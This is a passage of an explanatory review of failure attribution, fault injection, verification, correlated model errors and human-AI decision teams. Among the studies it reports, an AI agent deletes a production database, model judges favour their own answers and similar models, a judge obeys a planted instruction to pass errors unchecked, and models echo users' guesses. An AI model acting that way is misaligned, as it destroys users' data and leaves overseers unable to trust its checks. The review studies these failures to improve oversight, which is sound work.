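To repair a team, a developer needs to know which agent made the mistake and at which step. Identifying them is called failure attribution. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) targets the decisive error, the earliest action whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If no single correction is enough, it targets the action whose correction would help most.

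Suppose a search agent returns incomplete results at step 3, and a writing agent invents the missing figure at step 5. Wang and colleagues would treat the incomplete search as a minor fault, because a later agent could have noticed the gap and searched again. The invented figure hides the gap and misleads later agents. But a complete search would also have prevented the failure, so step 3 could count as the decisive error if the definition is read literally. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several steps as causes, which avoids having to choose between them.

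The main benchmark, Who&When, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 traces of failed runs in which people marked the agent and step responsible for the failure. According to Wang and colleagues, early methods found the responsible step about 15% of the time in traces of ten steps and almost never in traces of nearly a hundred steps.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked models to identify the step responsible for the failure. Their short traces averaged 9 steps and their long ones 29.

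| Model | Agent, short traces | Step, short traces | Agent, long traces | Step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 13% | 46% | 0% |

Even the best models picked the wrong step about half the time in short traces and three times out of five in long ones. The test sets contained only 63 short and 28 long traces, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on long traces is a single trace.

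Locating a failure approximately can still save a developer time. *DeFA* (2026) tested a method that examines steps one at a time on all 184 traces. It found the exact step 22% to 27% of the time and came within three steps about 60% of the time. This tolerance is generous on short traces, however, because in a nine-step trace, a guess at the middle step is within three steps of seven of the nine.

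Zheng and colleagues also looked for signs of the faulty step in the internal activity of small models. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on this activity. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe found the faulty step in 48% of short traces and 29% of long ones, far more often than the model did when prompted. The researchers conclude that the information is present in the model but doesn't appear in its answers. But the probe was trained on labelled traces from the same benchmark and the prompted model was not, so part of the probe's advantage may come from patterns such as where errors usually occur.

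Wang and colleagues use a language model to map which steps depend on which, choose a step that may have caused the failure, and estimate whether correcting nearby steps would have changed the result. This improved accuracy in identifying the faulty step by up to 8.27% over earlier methods. But the model estimates the effect of a correction without rerunning the task, and it is given the task's correct answer, which developers often don't have. *BLADE* (2026) tests failure attribution without that answer.

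A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, starts from successful runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers planted one error in each run and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. The location of the planted error is therefore known, whereas human annotators have to infer the cause of a failure afterwards. It is less certain that the planted error caused the failure if the rest of the run can vary, because a team that succeeds 80% of the time would fail in one run out of five without any planted error. Natural errors may also be harder to find than planted ones.

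Attributing a failure also requires access to the trace. Cemri and colleagues found that Manus, a commercial agent, succeeded on 60% of 30 programming tasks, but they could not classify its failures because the company does not release full traces. Zheng and colleagues cite *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) as evidence that complete traces substantially improve attribution.

### Planting faults to test recovery

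Fault injection means deliberately planting an error to see whether the system recovers. The outdated notice and the false financial figures in earlier experiments were simple examples. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) planted 15 types of fault by changing agents' instructions, rewriting their output or misdirecting their messages. They tested three teams, each with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.

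The robustness score considers only the tasks a team solved without a fault, and is the share of those tasks that it still solved with a fault present. The table compares MetaGPT, in which agents write code one after another, with Table-Critic, in which a judge checks answers about tables and can send them back for correction.

| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot work | 44% to 56% | over 89% |
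| An agent with two conflicting roles | 24% to 32% | 79% to 91% |
| An order to trust another agent blindly | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Contradictory or vague user instructions | at most 14% | 17% to 41% |
| Repeated or misdirected messages | over 93% | not tested |

MetaGPT handled the message faults well because ordinary software removed duplicates and filtered messages before the agents received them. Its shared message pool also helped. When the researchers removed important details from a plan, the agents could often find them in the pool, and the team kept over 90% of its successes. Camel, a pair of agents that shops on a simulated website, has no such pool and kept about 67%.

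The most surprising result came when the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to accept the first agent's answers without checking, then planted errors in them. GPT-5 obeyed and let nearly all of the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often challenged them anyway. This doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 is more reliable overall, because a model that ignores a bad instruction may also ignore a good one. With other faults, such as false facts planted in MetaGPT, GPT-5 recovered more often than DeepSeek-V3 (45% against 23%).

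Jia and colleagues conclude that loops recover better than pipelines, but the comparison supports this only loosely because each team had different tasks. They also ran each task only once per condition, so some of the losses may be ordinary variation between runs. A team that solves each task half the time would get a robustness score of only 50% if the tasks it had solved were rerun without any fault. The scores for vague instructions are also flawed because some teams had no way to ask the user for clarification. Asking is the right response when "sort by revenue descending" becomes "organize the data appropriately", because the new wording doesn't specify what the user wanted.

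Faults can also arise in transmission, even when every agent does its part correctly. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) delayed, dropped or damaged messages in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the run continued with no immediate sign of trouble. Lost evidence messages caused no silent failures because the next agent was left waiting. When part of the content was missing but the message still looked valid, 76.2% of failures were silent.

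Topology made a large difference to how often teams succeeded in runs with a fault. Teams that passed work along a single line succeeded in 3.3% of these runs, teams under a supervisor in 3.2%, and teams with a topology the researchers call flat in 53.0%. The flat topology was the same single line plus a direct connection that carried the worker's evidence to the agent that made the final decision. Almost all of its advantage came in runs where the fault hit the last handoff of evidence, because a second copy was available. When the fault hit an earlier request or observation, the flat team did no better than the others.

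Some teams recovered without a second connection because they could see the data again. In website administration tasks, 82 of 110 runs in the other two topologies received a later copy of the data after losing an observation, and 74 of these succeeded. All 28 runs that received no later copy failed. On the same faulty runs, switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat topology rescued 19% to 27%.

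## Checking work before it takes effect

Traces and planted faults help developers repair a team after it has failed. A verifier is a program, model or person that checks work before the team accepts it, and can stop errors before they do harm. How much a verifier helps depends on what it compares the work with and on whether it makes the same mistakes as the worker.

### Four kinds of check

Suppose a team of agents prepares invoices for a consultancy. One agent reads the hourly rate in the client's contract, another multiplies it by the hours worked, and a third writes the invoice.

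| Check | What it compares the invoice with | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test or formal rule | A written condition, such as that the lines add up to the total | A wrong sum | A wrong rate with a correct sum |
| Comparison with sources | The contract | A misread rate | A mistake in the contract |
| Review by another model | The reviewer's own reading and knowledge | An odd charge that no rule covers | A mistake the reviewer would also make |
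| Repetition with a vote | Other runs of the same job | An occasional slip | A mistake that most runs make |

An invoice can pass all four checks and still be wrong. If the team received an outdated contract, the lines add up, the rate matches that contract, the reviewer sees nothing odd, and every run produces the same amount. Catching this error requires outside information, such as a list of current contracts.

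Tests and formal rules are fast and usually give the same result every time, but a test covers only the inputs that someone thought of. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but only for the property that someone wrote down. The checking program can also be faulty. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) initially graded models with software that took the first letter it found as the answer, which made one wordy model's score wrong by 26 percentage points.

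Checking claims against sources can catch errors even if the worker and the verifier are the same model. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes this to the verifier's narrower job of looking up or recalculating a particular figure, when the worker could have looked up any of them. The verifier can also compare several runs and investigate where they differ. Errors still get through if nobody examines the claim or if the available evidence can't settle it.

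Some work is easier to check than to produce. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, takes much less time than solving it. But checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as stating it, so a reviewer without sources is less useful for factual work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found that, across nine benchmarks, checking produced larger gains in logic and mathematics than in factual recall.

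### Missed errors and false alarms

If workers err in 10% of cases and a reviewer misses 30% of those errors, 3% of cases pass with an error (0.10 × 0.30). If the reviewer tends to overlook the same things as the workers and misses 80% of their errors, 8% of cases pass with an error.

Reviewers also reject correct work. The table assumes that both reviewers reject 10% of it, and follows 1,000 cases.

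| | Reviewer misses 30% | Reviewer misses 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 70 | 20 |
| Errors passed | 30 | 80 |
| Correct work rejected | 90 | 90 |
| Correct work accepted | 810 | 810 |
| Share of accepted work that is wrong | 3.6% | 9.0% |

More than four out of five of the second reviewer's rejections are false alarms. Leaving aside the time and money spent on the review itself, the first reviewer is worth using if an error does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a false alarm (90/70), and the second only if it does at least 4.5 times as much (90/20).

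Lu and colleagues measure a reviewer by its verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example, the first reviewer's gain is 6.4 percentage points and the second's is 1.0. Plain accuracy can hide this difference. When 90% of the work is right, a reviewer that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a gain of zero.

In tests of 37 open-weight models, the gains from checking were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from a different model family. The stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work. One likely reason is that they already check while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of solutions from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

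False alarms do more damage when the worker accepts them. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medical questions where it and another agent disagreed and one of them was right. When instructed to evaluate the other agent's reasoning critically, it corrected 80% of its wrong answers but kept only 42% of its right ones. With a structured checking procedure, it corrected 57% and kept 67%. Overall accuracy was almost the same (61% and 62%) because half of the starting answers were wrong. Keeping right answers matters more in a team whose workers are usually right.

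### How often models make the same mistakes

A reviewer may miss 30% or 80% of errors, depending largely on how much its mistakes overlap with the worker's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

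The overlap was even greater on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

These figures give a rough miss rate for a reviewer that answers each question itself and rejects any answer that differs from its own. Such a reviewer misses an error only if it makes the same one. If it fails half of the questions the worker failed and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it misses 30% of the worker's errors. If it fails 92% of them and gives the same wrong answer on 87% of those, it misses 80%.

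More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One possible reason is that many of the questions strong models still get wrong are misleading or have a wrong answer key. But the finding also means that using better models for both the worker and the reviewer does not make their remaining errors independent.

Adding more reviewers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that k correlated judges are worth is approximately

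k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.2. The panel was right 72% of the time, although independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People often disagree about such sentences, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings.

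A vote among models cannot pick the right answer if no model has given it. Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. However, mistakes in the answer key would produce the same result, and 17 problems is a small sample.

A group of models can choose the wrong answer even when one of them has the right one. On the Colombian questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%.

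### Judges that prefer their own answers

Models also tend to accept their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images, without telling the reviewing model which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each model was as a reviewer and how convincing each model's errors were.

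LLM judges also favor models similar to themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between a judge's scores for other models and their similarity to the judge. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since strong judges resemble strong models, but an effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Shared errors can produce this pattern even if judges don't favor models from their own family or company. A judge that gets a question wrong marks the same wrong answer as right, whichever model wrote it, and marks the correct answer as wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

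The size of self-preference depends on the measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, the judge Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing ones. But Terra's answers came second overall in the study's ranking, so a fair judge would also have placed them above most others. Terra gave its own answers fewer points than other judges did, but this may only mean that it scores all answers strictly. It is fairer to compare how each judge ranks its own answers with how other judges rank them, and by that measure every judge favoured its own answers to some degree.

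### What a different reviewer adds

Developers often choose a reviewer from another company to avoid shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how much this can help. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept the same false claim with a probability of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

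If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, the chance that both are wrong is 0.5% when their errors are independent and 5% when they overlap as much as possible. It is 2.9% at a correlation of 0.36 and 2.2% at 0.26. Halving the first model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 gives 2.0%, so a more accurate reviewer can help as much as one whose errors are less correlated with the other model's.

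The correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured using classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. Same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and mixed pairs 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%).

Lu and colleagues found large gains from using a reviewer from a different model family, which seems to conflict with this result. But their reviewers judged answers that a model had produced, whereas Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge fixed claims that neither had written. A reviewer from another family may therefore avoid a model's bias toward its own reasoning but still have misconceptions that most models share.

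Gorbett and colleagues also show how to detect some shared errors without an answer key. The software prompts two models separately to say whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both answer yes only to "larger", the check misses the error because each model's answers are consistent. A model trained to avoid contradictions would pass the check more often without necessarily being right more often.

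In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, but this was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, did no better as a reviewer than Opus 4.6. Song excluded some records of uncertain origin and could not verify others, so the exact figures call for caution.

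### A million steps without an error

Another approach is to split a task into very small steps and repeat each one until enough answers agree. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

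Each agent made one move. It received a prompt containing the rules, a strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The software repeated the prompt until one answer had three more votes than any other, then passed the new positions to the next agent.

If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer gains a lead of k votes first with a probability of

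1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance of completing the puzzle is the chance of getting a single step right, raised to the power of 1,048,575. If 1% of votes are wrong, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of a perfect solution, and requiring a lead of four gives 99%. Without voting, the chance is practically zero. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks look feasible in theory.

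These forecasts assume that errors are independent, but the main result was measured in one full run. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and made every move correctly.

The evidence that errors were independent is weaker. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. With an error rate of about one in a thousand, each run would contain only about ten errors, so this result rules out a strong correlation but not a mild one. In the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting, and a few moves were much more error-prone than the rest for no apparent reason.

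The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. When the software allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if the errors were independent. Discarding suspicious answers removed some of these shared errors, probably because a model often breaks the format when its reasoning has gone wrong.

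The method depends on very small steps. An agent that makes 100 moves at once will usually get at least one wrong, even with an error rate of 1% per move. Wrong lists of moves also rarely match one another, so the number of attempts needed for a vote grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one right answer, and the next agent needed only a short list of disk positions. Having so little to pass on helps explain why splitting a sequential task worked here but failed in Minecraft, where the agents had to spend tokens on assignments and reports. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, so the run is best seen as a test of whether models can carry out instructions reliably.

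### A reliability figure that nobody measured

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to office work. The system splits a job into small actions and runs each one five times on cheap models from different companies. It then groups answers with the same meaning and chooses from the largest group. If too few answers agree, it adds runs, up to a total of 13. In one example, it checks a $47,832.15 invoice in eight actions, such as extracting the line items and checking the tax, and finds a $234.18 overcharge.

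The advertised result is 3.4 errors per million actions, a well-known standard in manufacturing, and a 14,700-fold improvement over a single model that errs 5% of the time. According to the appendix, the error rates are calculated from the formula for a majority vote among independent agents, not counted from observed errors. For 13 runs with a 5% error rate, that formula gives about one error per million, so 3.4 seems to be the target rather than the calculated result.

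The system's rules would also prevent it from reaching this rate. By default, the system accepts an answer once 60% of runs agree on it. If three out of five runs give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it without doing the extra runs.

Patel and colleagues report error correlations of about 0.4 between runs of one model, 0.18 when they varied the output more, and 0.08 between model families. Their formula for correlated errors assumes that all runs succeed or fail together in a share ρ of cases. With ρ = 0.08, the error rate is at least 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. With the correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured between judges, it would be about 20,000 per million, a 2.5-fold improvement on 50,000 instead of a 14,700-fold one.

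Combining repeated runs removes random variation but leaves any error the runs share. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Runs of the same model varied independently around that model's average for each question, but the averages themselves were wrong. Different models' averages also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.83 depending on the method.

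Repeating each step and voting on the answer suits tasks that split into steps with one right answer each. The right answer must be more likely than any particular wrong one, and software must be able to tell whether two answers match. Extracting figures from forms and applying fixed rules to records often meet these conditions. Writing, design and legal strategy usually do not, because good answers differ and each part depends on the whole. The plan that divides the task needs a separate check, because voting on each step cannot add a step that the plan left out.

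### Limits on messages and actions

Developers can also structure the system to reduce errors or limit the damage they do. One method is to use typed messages, which have fixed fields that accept only certain kinds of value. An invoice message might require a number for the amount and a date for the deadline, so that software can reject "soon" as a deadline. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) traces many gaps in verification to the lack of such guarantees in ordinary language. However, a type check won't catch a date that is valid but wrong.

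Typed messages have had mixed results. In *CypherMAS* (2026), free text raised success for seven of eleven models and lowered it for four. One small model went from 1% to 48% in teams with a central agent, while DeepSeek models were nearly perfect with free text and scored 69% with strict messages. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) found that plain text improved small local models' results by 37 percentage points but meant giving up automatic checks on the messages. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026), a small pilot with one model, found that typed tool descriptions reduced formatting errors, but the agent still completed none of the tasks.

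Structure helped more in *MAS-PromptBench* (2026), where automatically improving the agents' prompts raised scores by 4.3 with structured messages and 2.4 with partly structured ones. Gains were largest on questions that require agents to pass evidence along. A sensible compromise is to let a model reason in free text and put only its result into fixed fields, where software can check it.

Limited permissions restrict what an agent can do, whatever it outputs. Replit's assistant deleted a database by mistake, which an agent with read-only access could not have done. Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing work into very small steps makes such limits easier to set, because each agent needs little information and few permissions, but they did not measure the benefit. In the robot simulation, software that blocks forbidden actions stopped every faulty step that the planner's instructions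 had failed to prevent.

Errors do less harm when actions can be reversed. An agent can save an email as a draft, change a copy of a file or archive a record instead of deleting it. Suppose an irreversible error costs $1,000 and a reversible one costs $50 to undo. Irreversible errors would cost an average of $30 per case with the better reviewer from the earlier example, while reversible ones would cost only $4 even with the worse reviewer. This works only if someone notices the error while it can still be undone.

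Checkpoints are saved states from which a team can resume. Suppose a task has 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and a reliable check at the end shows whether anything went wrong. If the team has to start again after every failure, it needs an average of 273 steps. With a check and a saved state after every ten steps, it needs about 111. Patel and colleagues save the state after each completed action for this reason, but do not report how much time this saves. If the check misses an error, the team saves that error too, and every later restart begins from it.

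## People and language models deciding together

A person can also check a model's work before it takes effect. In medicine, for instance, a model may suggest a diagnosis while a doctor makes the decision. In experiments, such teams usually do better than the person alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone.

### Whom to follow on each case

Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose the same 100 patients.

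| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 70 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 15 | 5 |

The doctor alone is right 80 times and the model 85 times. But they make mistakes on different patients, so at least one of them is right in 95 cases. A doctor who always knew when to follow the model would get all 95 right. If the doctor accepts every answer from the model, the team gets only 85 right, the same as the model alone.

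The gain depends on the 25 patients for whom either the doctor or the model is right, but not both. To beat the model, the doctor has to pick the right answer for more than 15 of them, or 60%. Tossing a coin would give an average of 82.5 right answers overall, fewer than the model alone. As models get better, people need better judgement to add anything. If a newer model gets 22 of these 25 patients right, the doctor has to choose correctly more than 88% of the time to improve on it.

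The National Academies committee doubted that mixed teams would automatically beat people or AI systems working alone. In its view, people need to understand and control the system, trust it to the right degree, and make accurate decisions from its input.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe a study in which an AI system was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system's help, which was still less accurate than the system alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help, which was more accurate than either the people or the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system.

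### Two analyses of earlier experiments

The 2024 analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive value means the mixed team did better.

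| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed team against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Mixed team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In the 2024 analysis, teams of a person and an AI did better than either partner alone when the person was the better one (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). The teams also did worse than the better partner alone when choosing between fixed options (−0.27). They did slightly better on creative tasks such as writing (+0.19), but this estimate comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

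In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results when the person and the AI divided the work, compared with both the person alone and the better of the two working alone. These experiments may differ from the rest in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused the improvement.

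Only 171 of the 1,955 newer results include a test of the AI alone, so the −0.35 comes from a small part of the evidence. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses reach the same conclusion from almost entirely different experiments.

Outperforming the better of the person and the model is a demanding standard for the pair, because an organisation may not know in advance which of them is better. Where the law requires a person to decide, comparing the pair with the person alone is more useful.

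### More advertisements, but no more clicks

A mixed team can produce more without producing better work. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or a GPT-4o agent. Each team had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad.

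People working with an agent produced 50% more ads per person than people working with a human partner. Teams of two people still produced about a third more ads in total than teams of one person and an agent, because they had two people working.

Independent raters scored the mixed teams' ad text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale. Their images scored 0.14 points lower, and their ads were more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in the share of viewers who clicked, the cost per click or the time people spent reading the report. Ju and Aral estimate that the better text raised the click rate by about 1%, too little to show up in the overall comparison.

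People who sent their agent task-related messages made better ads than people who chatted with it socially. The researchers did not assign these styles, however, and people with more experience of AI may both write better instructions and make better ads. The experiment also had no people or agents working alone, so it can't show whether a mixed team does better than a person or an agent alone.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

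### Physicians who ignore good advice

People under-rely on a model when they reject or overlook good advice. This may explain the results of a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises. Physicians with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, against 74% for those without, and the difference was not significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

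A newer trial had similar results. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 American physicians cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. The physicians wrote better plans with AI than without it, but their plans were worse than those of many models working alone.

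The physicians often left out valuable steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. When they used AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case. Wu and colleagues calculate that adding the missing suggestions would have produced better plans than either the physicians or the model did. But the calculation adds only suggestions that experts judged good, and a physician would first have to tell them from the bad ones.

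### Physicians who follow wrong advice

Over-reliance is the opposite error, in which people accept wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

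In a trial, physicians who received correct AI recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who received wrong recommendations in three cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the wrong advice affected only those three cases, it lowered scores by about 28 points in each. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

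Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

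The same physicians can over-rely on a language model in some cases and under-rely on it in others. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a system that looks up medical literature and cites its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

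| First answers | Decisions | Physician's final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 (64%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 (65%) |

The physicians thus missed about a third of the chances to correct themselves and gave up about a third of their right answers when CORA was wrong. The counts imply that CORA's answers were right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians using CORA did worse than CORA alone. If they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or CORA had it, they would have scored 94%.

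### Why fluent errors are hard to notice

People often show doubt when they make mistakes, for example by hesitating or answering vaguely, but a language model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* (Passerini, Gema and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting paradox that people must already know the right answer to be sure of spotting a wrong one. Fluent language could plausibly increase over-reliance, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of this.

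*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people with limited time and attention may accept a model's answer because checking it is too demanding. They also find it hard to predict where a model will fail, because its success in one subject may reveal little about another. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people used a model with planted misinformation for quizzes, summaries and travel plans. Those who relied on it too much often skipped reading the material, copied whole paragraphs and accepted false claims even after hesitating.

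Models also tend to agree with their users. If a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis in the question, the model may confirm it, and the doctor and the model then seem to have reached the same conclusion independently when they have not. However, Passerini and colleagues warn that a bad first experience or inconsistent answers can make people distrust a model even when it is right.

Over-reliance may be less common in daily practice than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. Software could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying from the chatbot, but it doesn't show how the physicians responded when the chatbot was wrong.

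### Explanations, warnings and stated confidence

Explanations can help people check an answer, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. In other experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

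This may reconcile the two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from explanations, while in the 2026 one, teams with explanations gained more over the person alone than teams without them. If explanations simply make people accept more advice, they help when the model is usually right. In the example with 100 patients, the doctor and the model disagree on 25 cases where one of them is right, and the model is right in 15 of those. A doctor who accepted more of its answers indiscriminately would therefore still gain on average, but the team could not exceed the model's own 85% this way.

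Stated confidence made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis either. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding that people rely less on a model that expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". Relying on it less improves decisions only if the model expresses uncertainty mainly when it is wrong. In the debates between agents described earlier, average stated confidence was almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones. A general warning is even less informative because it is the same for every answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites a randomised trial in which the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" failed.

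Warnings specific to each case have worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians assessed six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the advice contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average of those given by three models from other families.

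Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Other models may catch planted errors more easily than the ones ChatGPT makes on its own, because models often make the same mistakes.

### Showing sources and answering first

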